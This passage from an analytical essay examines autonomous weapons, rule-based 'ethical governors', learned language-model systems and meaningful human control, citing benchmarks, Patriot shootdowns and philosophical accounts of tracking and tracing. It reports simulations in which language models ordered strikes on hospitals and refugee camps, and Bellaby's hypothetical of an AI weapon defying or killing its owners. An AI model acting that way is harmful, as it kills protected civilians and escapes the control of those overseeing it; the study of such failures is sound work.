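Schieman, who teaches philosophy at the American military academy at West Point, breaks the problem of following the law into three difficulties:

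- **Laws are of different kinds.** A computer command names a condition and an action. A rule of chess may permit a move, such as castling, and leave the player to decide when to make it. "Treat people with respect" covers countless situations and describes none of them. The laws of war include rules at many points along this range.
- **Words shift in meaning.** A parent who says "don't hit people" probably means "unless they are hurting you", and then has to explain how much force is necessary. Terms like "proportionate" and "suffering" raise the same problem, and communities may understand them differently.
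- **Rules depend on other rules.** The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which nobody could work out from the words alone. Someone applying the rule has to know how others have interpreted it, and to weigh it against every other rule that bears on the case.

The governor handles the variety of rules to some extent, since it stores both prohibitions and obligations. It avoids the other two difficulties because people settle what the rules mean and how to resolve conflicts between them before they write the formulas. This works for rules about cemeteries, but the machine cannot interpret a rule in a case those people had not considered.

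Schieman does not think the difficulties are insoluble, since people overcome them. He also takes seriously the reply, on Arkin's behalf, that commanders need machines whose conduct complies with the law, whether or not the machines follow legal rules in any deeper sense. A system trained on examples might comply without any written formula.

### Doing right for no reason

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections meant to hold however good the technology became. They began with McDowell's thesis of anti-codifiability and argued that a machine running on a list of rules will sometimes make moral mistakes, even with perfect information about the facts.

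This is a strong objection to the governor, but a learned system does not need a complete list. Suchman anticipated this reply in a note, arguing that learning programs still depend on data in specified formats and are not open to whatever a situation may bring. That was a fair description of the programs of 2016. Current language models accept a description of almost any situation, so testing is now needed to find out whether they have enough judgement.

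The other objection Purves and his colleagues raise applies even if a machine could decide as well as a person. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but is never moved by moral considerations. They also imagine a racist who enlists to kill members of a group he hates, but happens to kill only enemy combatants. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if his conduct was faultless. The three philosophers infer that it matters whether those who kill act for the right reasons, and they think a machine cannot act for reasons at all.

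They accept that other considerations could outweigh this one, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept that, oddly, their argument counts against a landmine that can tell soldiers from children, because that mine would choose whom to kill, but not against an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it. They agree that the smarter mine could still be better overall. If so, the wrong of killing without reasons must be fairly minor compared with the wrong of killing a child.

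Michael Robillard answered them in 2018 with a dilemma. If an autonomous weapon is not an agent, its apparent decisions are those of the people who designed and launched it, and those people may have had good reasons. If it is an agent, it can respond to reasons. Either way, he argued, the idea of a weapon that truly decides but has no reasons for its decisions makes no sense. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees with the view that such weapons are not agents and writes that they merely "execute processes" for the people who use them.

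Robillard's answer works well when the weapon hits what its commander had in mind. It is less satisfying in the armoured-vehicle case. The commander had an excellent reason to destroy enemy armour, but nobody considered these villagers or had any reason to kill them. The same is true, though, of people killed when a shell hits a house that everyone believed was empty. If the objection succeeds against autonomous weapons, it seems to succeed against much ordinary warfare too.

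This objection does not depend on how engineers build the machine, so it applies equally to a learned system and to the governor. It therefore gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Testing language models on the laws of war

Researchers have tested learned systems on the law in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the test. The easiest test is whether a system refuses an openly illegal request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight language models received 322 prompts asking for help with violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent.

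Language models also seem to do well on tests of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 shared the best score, 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model scored 81.1 per cent. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

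The questions mostly test whether a model can recognise a rule. In one of them, an attack would kill 15 civilians and destroy an important target. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The model does not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which would be the hard part for a commander.

Models have done worse when they had to choose targets for themselves. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which one language model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. The possible targets included military ones, a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city. GPT-4o ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about a third of its simulations, Gemini 2.5 in a sixth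 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in two-thirds. For attacks on civilian and dual-use targets, the average expected civilian deaths per strike rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them.

GPT-4o could refuse unlawful requests and recite the rules almost perfectly, and still sometimes order an attack on a civilian target. It averaged 1.5 civilian strikes per simulation, in which six countries took up to three actions each turn for 14 turns, or up to 252 actions in total. That is only about one strike in every 170 actions, but a military staff that ordered civilian strikes at that rate would be dismissed.

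A governor would have stopped all of these strikes, because the list of actions labelled the targets. Combining a learned planner with hand-written prohibitions makes sense, but only for targets whose protected status someone has already recorded.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice legal limits that nobody points out. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Experts in military law supplied checklists for marking the answers. The table gives the results for five of the models.

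| Model | Decisions that complied with the law | Relevant legal limits that the model mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

The two columns rise and fall together. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because a model did not recognize that a legal limit applied, and that few happened because it recognized the limit and disregarded it. The weakest models approved attacks on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. The strongest made subtler errors, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several aims. This pattern fits Schieman's third difficulty, since the models had to pick out the right rule from everything they had learned.

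The scores should be read with some caution, because the three language models that marked the answers were also among those being tested. The experts had also reduced proportionality to a checklist so that the markers could apply it, much as Arkin's laboratory reduced it to a table. The 92 per cent score meets Arkin's standard only if officers would score lower on the same scenarios.

Model size is a more practical problem for weapons. The strong models ran in data centres, which a munition can reach only over a radio link that can be jammed. The last two models in the table are small enough to run on a gaming laptop, where they took about half a minute to reach a decision. When the researchers compressed them to save memory, they became somewhat faster but complied with the law much less often. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. These tests date from January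 and February 2026, and both large and small models have improved since, but an army should still test the version it will deploy.

All of these tests, like Oka's city-guide test, describe the situation in words, so they don't test whether a munition could recognise it from camera images. Given a description of an armoured vehicle carrying wounded villagers, a good model would very probably hold fire, whereas the governor would need a constraint written for that purpose. This is real progress on the difficulties that Suchman and Schieman described.

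### What an inspector can find

Replacing the governor with a learned system would also make the weapon harder to inspect. A lawyer who understands logical notation can read the governor's constraints before a mission and notice that one is missing. After a bad strike, investigators can see which checks the attack passed and which facts the program relied on. They can then add a constraint about vehicles carrying wounded people and know that the ban on attacking hospitals is unchanged.

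A learned system has no such list. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that contain the rule about hospitals. Engineers can train it on examples of armoured ambulances, but the training may change how it responds to other vehicles, so they have to retest everything. Schieman worries that nobody could be sure such a system had learned the right rule. For example, it might have learned to spare vehicles with a red cross on the side. It would then pass every test in which ambulances carry one.

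Language models can write out their reasons, and Li and colleagues found that models that reasoned step by step before answering broke the law less often. This written reasoning is useful to an inspector, but it is not a record of the calculation that produced the decision, and it may omit a consideration that affected the answer. By contrast, when the governor reports that a constraint blocked an attack, that constraint really did block it.

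The governor was never fully open to inspection either. Its formulas are readable, but the statement "target identified" comes from image-recognition software, which today would almost certainly be a learned system. Suppose the designers add the constraint about wounded people, but the recognition software misses stretchers in 20 per cent of cases. Even with a perfect rule, the governor will let the munition strike one in five vehicles carrying stretchers. The designers could discover this only by testing the software on pictures of stretchers, not by inspecting the rules.

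Testing therefore matters for both designs, but people still lack good measures of what to test. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts to develop measures of how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to carry it out.

### Whether the weapon has to know the law

Arkin and most of his critics agree that an autonomous weapon needs some ability to apply the law. *Warfare* (2026) takes this view, stating that a machine "could not be used unless it were able to understand context" and tell proper targets from improper ones. Wood thinks this is a mistake. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law has never required it to. The duty of distinction falls on the people who attack and governs how they use their weapons.

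Wood illustrates this with an enemy headquarters in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there, and the target is important enough that an attack killing up to 20 civilians would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small autonomous drone that shoots anyone in uniform or armed. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill between three and five civilians. Wood argues that the drone is lawful despite these errors. Since attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, he thinks they would normally have to use it.

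A critic might answer that the bomb kills the cleaner by accident, while the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that the drone does not pick anyone out in the legal sense, because it is not an agent. The person who launched it was attacking the headquarters, as a person who dropped the bomb would have been.

The example is persuasive, but it depends on the alternative being a bomb. If soldiers could raid the building and would shoot only one civilian, the same duty of precaution would count against the drone. The example also assumes that the attacker knows about the mops. Wood's general argument depends on similar knowledge, because he holds that a limited weapon is lawful if its user can predict its failures well enough to judge the risk. He argues convincingly that distinction does not justify a ban on all autonomous weapons, which would include those that shoot down missiles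 at sea, but his argument gives less guidance on failures that nobody predicted.

Wood and Suchman differ most clearly over vehicles. In a war between regular armies, Wood writes, attacking equipment is largely "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition", in which the weapon has to establish whether something is a tank. Suchman counts a vehicle with people in it as a human target, so attacking it requires judgement about who they are. With the villagers' vehicle, recognising the object correctly leads to the wrong result. Wood could accept this and still say that such cases are rare enough in a tank battle for the weapon to be lawful there. That seems right if the battle is in an empty desert, but much more doubtful if it is in a valley full of villages.

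Wood also relies on a principle from a trial after the Second World War, that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. If nobody could have expected villagers to use an armoured vehicle as an ambulance, the commander who launched the munition may have broken no law. Once the first strike on such a vehicle became known, other commanders in the area could no longer call it unforeseeable, and they would have to consider that risk before launching the same munition again.

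## What follows for meaningful human control?

The legal test for the commander who launched the munition is what he could reasonably have known. That test does not settle how well he should understand the munition beforehand, or whether somebody should be able to stop it when it finds the villagers' vehicle. Accounts of meaningful human control are meant to answer those questions, and what they imply depends partly on whether the munition can act beyond its rules. If it cannot, people must either catch unforeseen situations themselves or make them rare, and if it can, they must decide how far to trust it.

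### What the commander has to know

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics critical of these weapons, proposed a very demanding definition. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to "any change or unanticipated situations" since planning the attack, and a way to call off the attack quickly. The commander in the armoured-vehicle case would have to watch through the munition's camera for two hours to come close to meeting this definition.

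Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, rejected this standard because war has hardly ever met it. Soldiers have attacked places they could not see since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not call back a stone after launching it. Horowitz and Scharre asked for three things instead. The people using a weapon must make informed, conscious decisions. Users must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must be designed and tested, and its users trained, well enough for them to control it effectively.

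The commander can meet all three requirements and the munition will still strike the villagers. He decided deliberately, he had good reason to think that armour in the area belonged to the enemy, and the munition had passed its tests. Horowitz and Scharre worry about weapons that could do great harm in unanticipated situations, but most of their remedies, such as realistic testing and time limits, come before launch. The comparison with the catapult is also weaker than it looks, because a stone lands within seconds, while the situation on the ground can change during the two hours that the munition loiters.

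Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could respond to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see an excellent reason to go into the street and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process and set two conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

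Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. It must also do so if circumstances change, for example by registering whether or not children are at the target. A well-known image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this test because it was detecting the snow behind the wolves, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The munition has the same fault. The commander wants to destroy armour because the enemy fights with it, but the munition responds to shape and heat and would strike a vehicle even if no one was fighting with it.

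Tracking allows for degrees, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only enough reliability for the purpose. A weapon that fails with one strange vehicle in a thousand might be reliable enough, and somebody has to set the threshold. Tracking also doesn't make a weapon good. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, and is guilty because of that control.

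Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver could not control the car at the moment of the crash but had chosen to drink beforehand. This condition can easily fail without anyone meaning harm. Suppose the programmers know the munition cannot recognise an improvised ambulance, but regard its use as the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the munition can do. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

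### Control that varies with the weapon

Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think any single standard of human control will be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others. They first identify three roles for the human. A person must act as a fail-safe by stopping attacks that go wrong, be someone a court can hold to account, and make the moral decision about life and death, since a machine is not a moral agent. They then adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

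| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects targets | Approves each one before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Watches and can stop an attack |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the mission beforehand |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, written as conditional rules about a weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles might operate at level 4. The ability to loiter, learn or swarm would be a reason for more control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept level 5 only if the limits on area and time were so narrow that the person's choice really determined the target.

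Two hours over a marked area is unlikely to qualify. The rules would therefore require a person to approve the attack, which gives the villagers a chance of being spared. But the exceptions are also codified rules, and the diplomats who write them cannot foresee everything either. For example, they would permit Level 3 against crewed vehicles in a desert, on the assumption that no civilians are there. If refugees crossed that desert in a captured troop carrier, their lives would depend on how carefully one person looked before approving the attack.

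Mary Cummings, the former fighter pilot who wrote about misread school buses in *Technology and Society*, doubts that control in the moment is worth so much, because people make many mistakes under pressure. She would instead have people certify weapons based on rigorous testing. Heller's proposal to move the human decision earlier has a similar aim. Testers cannot certify a weapon for a situation they never thought of, but they can refuse to certify it for places where such situations are likely. Cummings's evidence that engineers could not predict when image recognition would fail is a good reason to refuse certification for a valley full of villages.

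Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, also looks for human control before the attack. He draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people reason sensibly about a simplified picture of the world because the whole is too complex for them. Schraagen thinks weapons are likewise autonomous only within a simplified picture that people have given them. He distinguishes platform autonomy, the ability to select and engage targets, from mission autonomy, which covers what the weapon should do and under which constraints. Mission decisions belong to people, often hundreds of them, whose planning may take months. He compares looking only at the weapon's last few seconds to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the hospital's organisation made likely.

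This describes the armoured-vehicle case well, because the simplified picture leaves out the villagers' use of the vehicle. It explains where the mistake came from, but it does not ensure that anyone would notice it in time.

### Can a supervisor step in?

If no machine can act beyond its rules, only a person can notice that the villagers' vehicle should not be a target, and people sometimes notice such things very late. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) quotes an account of an American attack on a Serbian radar on 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war. An officer in an F-15E fighter was steering a guided bomb by hand, using the infrared picture from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer announced that he was ditching the bomb and steered it into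 an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

The American Patriot air-defence system provides the opposite evidence. During the invasion of Iraq, on 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed, as it often had in exercises. The battery needed a person's approval to fire. The operator gave it, and the battery's missile killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call such uncritical trust in a machine's output automation bias.

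Commanders then put the batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, one battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently without knowing or remembering that it was in automatic mode, and it fired. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators could not establish why the missile hit the aircraft.

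A person could have prevented each shootdown. The operator who approved the attack on the Tornado had a real veto and did not use it. The operator who brought the battery to "ready" did not understand what effect this would have, so the decision failed to meet even the modest requirement of being informed. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. But with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition flights, there were an enormous number of opportunities for such a mistake.

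Scharre still values the people in the loop, because they stopped the errors from multiplying. A fully automatic Patriot with the same fault could have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. His fail-safe limits the damage from a failure but may not prevent the first one. It would come too late for the villagers the munition hit, but it could save the next vehicle if somebody finds out who was inside theirs.

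He separates three jobs that the F-15E crew did at once: guiding the weapon, judging whether the attack was right, and watching for anything going wrong. He thinks machines can take over the guiding and leave people the other two. But the officer kept watching the picture because guiding the bomb required it. Schraagen cites Mica Endsley's research on what she calls the automation conundrum: the better an automated system works, the less able people are to take over when it fails. An operator who has approved 400 correct targets in a row may see only what he expects in the next picture.

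Supervision seems to work best when the person has a narrow question to answer. The American C-RAM guns that protect bases from rockets and mortar shells automatically create no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no aircraft is in the way. It is much harder to judge whether a troop carrier is still part of a fighting force. An operator might need a long look from several angles, and a rule that gives him ten seconds would let him do little more than press a button.

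He also needs a working link. Scharre describes three ways to program an uncrewed weapon for the loss of its link. It can attack only targets that a person has already approved, do the same but also use limited force in self-defence, or go on attacking new targets by itself. Under the first option, the munition would not attack the villagers unless someone had already approved an attack on their vehicle. Under the last, jamming would make no difference to their chances if the munition needed no one's approval even with a working link.

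### Making surprises rare

Instead of relying on someone to catch a surprise, users can make one less likely by limiting how long and how widely a weapon operates. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack a radar whose position nobody knew. If both had the same fault in their target recognition, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long, and a larger area, in which to meet something that triggered it. The pilot who fires a HARM can also consider whether the particular radar stands beside a school, while the Harpy's user can only judge the area in general.

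Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about cars. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it drives in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Similarly, the munition's commander could authorize it to operate for ten minutes over a stretch of road where scouts have just seen an enemy column, instead of for two hours over the whole area. The villagers would probably not be on that stretch of road during those ten minutes.

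Such limits work without a radio link and without anyone having to notice a problem. Planners also do not have to identify each danger in advance, because a short flight exposes the munition to fewer surprises of every kind. But the limits also put some targets out of reach, and people have to know which limits matter. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters nearly crashed when all their onboard computers failed as they crossed the International Date Line. Everyone knew where the line was, but testers had not discovered what crossing it would do to the software.

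Some military lawyers argue that existing procedures for choosing targets would impose suitable limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists questions a general would have to consider before launching one. These include whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether enemies could tamper with its software and whether the general's staff could shut it down at once. A limit on time and area makes several of these questions easier to answer.

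Rare surprises still matter in a large campaign. Suppose that each engagement carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a surprise. The chance of at least one surprise in *n* engagements is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 63 per cent for 100 engagements. If every uncaught surprise ends in a wrong strike, different safeguards would have the following effects, based on invented figures for how well they work.

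| Safeguard | Chance of at least one wrong strike in 100 engagements |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| A supervisor who catches half the surprises | 39% |
| Limits that make surprises ten times rarer | 10% |
| Both | 5% |

Limits do better here only because of the numbers chosen. A supervisor who caught 19 surprises out of 20 would do better than the limits, and one who approved everything would add nothing. Before relying on its supervisors, an army can and should measure how often they catch errors planted in exercises. It will find it harder to measure how much rarer the limits make surprises, because nobody has a list of the surprises. An army that can use both safeguards has little reason to choose between them.

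Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that limiting the area a weapon can search may not satisfy even its own users. An early version could search for vehicles by itself inside an area its operator had set. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick out the target with a laser.

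### The same flaw in every copy

The calculation assumes that surprises are independent, which is often false for machines. Munitions with the same governor would share its gaps. Scharre argues more generally that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every other weapon of the same type, whereas thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

Suppose that 100 munitions share a flaw, and that conditions in a campaign have a 1 per cent chance of triggering it. If they do, every munition makes a wrong strike. The expected number of wrong strikes is one, as it was with independent surprises, but a large number of them is far more likely. Independent surprises will probably cause one or two wrong strikes in a campaign, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. The shared flaw has a 99 per cent chance of causing none and a 1 per cent chance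 of causing 100, so an army could fight several campaigns without any sign of the problem.

The villagers' vehicle is closer to the shared kind of surprise. Once people in one valley start carrying their wounded in captured troop carriers, the whole fleet is exposed to the same surprise until a person changes its instructions.

This is the best argument for supervisors, even slow and imperfect ones. Scharre compares them to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. If people must approve each launch and learn the result of the last one, they may stop after a second or third ambulance is hit, but they cannot do so if an army launches all 100 munitions within a minute. Sensible limits on autonomous weapons would therefore cover the number in the air at once, as well as the area and time in which they operate.

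Human supervisors are not wholly independent of one another either. The Army investigation blamed the culture of the whole Patriot community, whose operators had learned the same habits of trusting the system. If every operator has learned to accept what the screen shows, many operators may catch few more of the system's errors than one would.

### A weapon that could refuse

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that it would be no improvement if machines could act beyond their rules. He distinguishes machines that are autonomous, because they act without supervision but within the limits of their code, from machines that have autonomy in the sense philosophers apply to people. A machine of the second kind could examine and reject anything its builders gave it, including its most basic principles.

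Bellaby concludes that an AI's ability to defy its owners is "too unstable and unreliable a feature" for a weapon. If the AI valued all human lives equally, it would have no reason to prefer its own side, and it might calculate that killing its owners would do less harm overall. It might also look further ahead and decide that hunger or climate change mattered more than the war. Its builders could forbid these conclusions, but that would remove its autonomy and make it a complicated automatic machine again.

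The argument is convincing for a machine that can revise all its principles, but the munition does not need that ability to spare the villagers. It needs to recognise that attacking this vehicle would not serve the purpose of the order, which it can do without questioning that purpose. Many useful designs are possible between a machine that strikes whatever fits a profile and one that can reconsider which side it is on.

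Schraagen also expects commanders to reject weapons that change their own rules while in use, because an unpredictable weapon might break the rules of engagement. This is a good reason to forbid learning after activation. It is a weaker objection to a system that engineers train and test beforehand and then leave unchanged, even if that system can respond sensibly to situations outside its training. Soldiers also respond to new situations without changing their principles.

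Another of Bellaby's arguments applies to the designs in between. A machine that learns from examples has to guess in cases the examples did not cover, and its guesses may get worse as cases become less familiar. The machine cannot bear responsibility for its guesses, so its commanders must. Bellaby would punish them for any unjustified harm as if they had caused it themselves, even though they could not control or reasonably predict the machine's decision. He takes this as a reason not to use such weapons.

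That would be a harsher rule than the one commanders live under today. International criminal law generally makes a commander liable for a subordinate's crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The subordinate shares the blame. When a munition makes the decision, there is no subordinate to share it, so either the commander takes more blame than he seems to deserve or nobody takes part of it. Bellaby is right that a more capable machine would not remove this problem, though it could make the problem rarer if it made fewer wrong decisions.

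### Orders that state a purpose

Armies already rely on soldiers, who can refuse orders and do things nobody expected. Bellaby uses the comparison with soldiers to show what machines lack, since a soldier can always refuse an order and should refuse an unethical one. But the comparison also counts against his claim that the ability to defy orders makes an agent useless in war. Prussian officers liked to tell of a prince who rebuked a major for a blunder. When the major said he had only followed orders, the prince replied that the king had made him an officer so that he would know when not to obey.

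Under mission command, the commander's intent is the purpose of an order and the situation that should exist at the end. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that the brigade can cross. If she learns at ten that the brigade has crossed elsewhere, she can leave before noon. If she finds the bridge destroyed, she may look for a ford. She can depart from the method because she knows the purpose, but she still may not shell the town to speed up the crossing, because the intent comes with limits.

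Commanders accept this freedom in subordinates for reasons that only partly apply to a munition. They have trained with their subordinates, know how they think, and extend trust gradually, starting with small tasks. Subordinates can ask what an order means, and afterwards they have to explain what they did and can face punishment for it. Engineers can give a machine the purpose of an order in words, and current language models can work out much of what follows from it. An army can also extend trust to a machine in stages, but punishing a munition would achieve nothing.

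Engineers can put the same munition through the same test 10,000 times, which would be impractical with a lieutenant, and so learn far more about how it interprets an order. But if it still misinterprets the word "armour" in some unusual situation, every copy will make the same mistake, whereas some of a thousand lieutenants would probably get it right.

People ordinarily say that a general controls an army, although the general cannot see most of the soldiers or stop any one of them from firing. According to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a commander controls an outcome if giving the order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and not giving it would prevent it. The commander does not have to take part in what happens between the order and the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require anyone to be close to an action in space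 or time, so they reject the view that a person must always start each attack shortly before it happens.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a commander can claim this kind of control only if the real battlefield resembles the one he pictured. He can't be confident that it does in a crowded, fast-changing place. This objection is decisive for a munition that follows fixed rules, because an unforeseen situation is by definition unlike the ones he pictured.

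A munition that can adapt might escape the objection. A thermostat keeps a room at a predictable temperature by varying the heating, and requiring a predictable amount of heating would make the temperature unpredictable. Scharre similarly observes that nobody can predict exactly when a self-driving car will stop or turn, and that this freedom is the reason for building one. A commander may likewise care more about whether the munition destroys fighting vehicles and spares the wounded than about whether it flies low or turns away. If it can vary its actions to secure that result, the commander has more control over the outcome, though less over the means.

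The thermostat analogy has a weakness, because no sensor measures whether the people in a vehicle are still part of the fighting in the direct way that a thermostat measures temperature. The munition would have to infer this from stretchers, movements and gestures, and a wrong inference would lead to a wrong outcome without anyone noticing.

### Could improvising count as control?

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, whether or not anyone wrote the response in advance. In an unforeseen situation, a fixed rule may be unable to do this. Suppose that the munition detects the wounded, infers that striking them would not serve the commander's purpose, and makes a low pass to find out more. It would then come closer to satisfying the tracking condition than a munition that followed its instructions to the letter, and so, on this account, could be under better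 human control.

But it would have to improvise for the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In one of their examples, rain has stopped play at Wimbledon and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final. A man sees Federer about to beat Nadal and turns off the television, sure that Federer has won this year. Federer does go on to win, so the man's belief is true, but he does not know it, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

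A munition that spared the villagers because the sun was in its camera would be in the same position as that man. It has to spare them because they are wounded and out of the fight, so it would have struck if the same vehicle had been carrying its original crew into battle. Testers can check this by changing one fact at a time. They can remove the stretchers, arm the passengers, or reverse the vehicle's direction, and see whether the decision changes when, and only when, it should.

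On this account, control must also be demonstrable, so a munition that improvises well is not enough if nobody can tell that it does. If its true error rate in surprising situations were 1 per cent, it would pass 300 independent tests without a mistake about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. A clean record over 300 tests is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but only for surprises like those in the tests. A separate team could invent the tests, as DARPA arranged in its programme on novelty, to keep the builders from preparing for them, but that team could still miss things that villagers will think of.

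Tracing is harder to satisfy. Somebody must be able to understand what the munition can do and what effects it may have. That is difficult if it can do anything it judges to serve the commander's purpose, including attacking a bus because it has inferred that fighters are inside. It is much easier if the munition may use its judgement only to hold fire. Every target it strikes must then still match the profile and lie within the area and time the commander approved, so he can assess the worst case much as he would for a munition with fixed rules.

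The restriction must require that the conditions for the attack hold again at the moment of the strike, because a munition that holds off and strikes the same vehicle 20 minutes later may hit it beside a market. Holding off may also lead to deaths on the commander's own side, and a low pass can frighten a driver off the road. People can state these risks in advance, as tracing requires.

In the armoured-vehicle case, the commander could give such a munition the purpose of depriving the enemy of vehicles it is using to fight, as well as a target profile. If the wounded were visible, the munition could hold off, send him a picture and explain why. If jamming had cut the link, it could make a low pass or leave. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count this as control, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person to choose the target, because the machine would be making the moral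 decision whenever it struck.

Their demand is easier to defend if all the wounded are inside with the hatches shut. The munition would then detect no reason to hold fire, however well it could interpret its orders, and a person looking at the same picture might see none either. Limiting the munition to a short flight over a road where scouts had just seen the enemy would still protect the villagers, since it would probably never find them. A careful operator might also save them if he had heard from a local unit that people were moving their wounded in captured vehicles. But he would be less likely to check if the munition had correctly held fire a dozen times that week.

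## What do governments require of weapons that adapt?

The government whose army buys the munition partly decides how freely the weapon may interpret its orders. Official documents on autonomous weapons differ on whether a machine should act in ways nobody foresaw. Some present this ability as the reason for building an autonomous system, some allow it within limits, and some treat it as grounds for a ban.

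### An American roadmap and an American directive

In the early 2010s, the US Department of Defense set out its plans for uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and ships in the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*. The roadmap distinguished automatic systems, which carry out a fixed program, from autonomous ones, which could pursue a goal in unpredictable situations. An autonomous system would also work out which information mattered for a decision. Suchman thought only trained people could provide this kind of openness. The department was hoping for machines that could invent ways to reach a goal and cope with the frame problem. People would still set the goal, and the description did not require the machine to recognise when that goal no longer made sense.

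The roadmap was a plan for research and purchasing, whereas Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is binding policy. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the 2023 version was still in force in spring 2026. The directive would cover the munition because it applies to "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection" (text annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2023).

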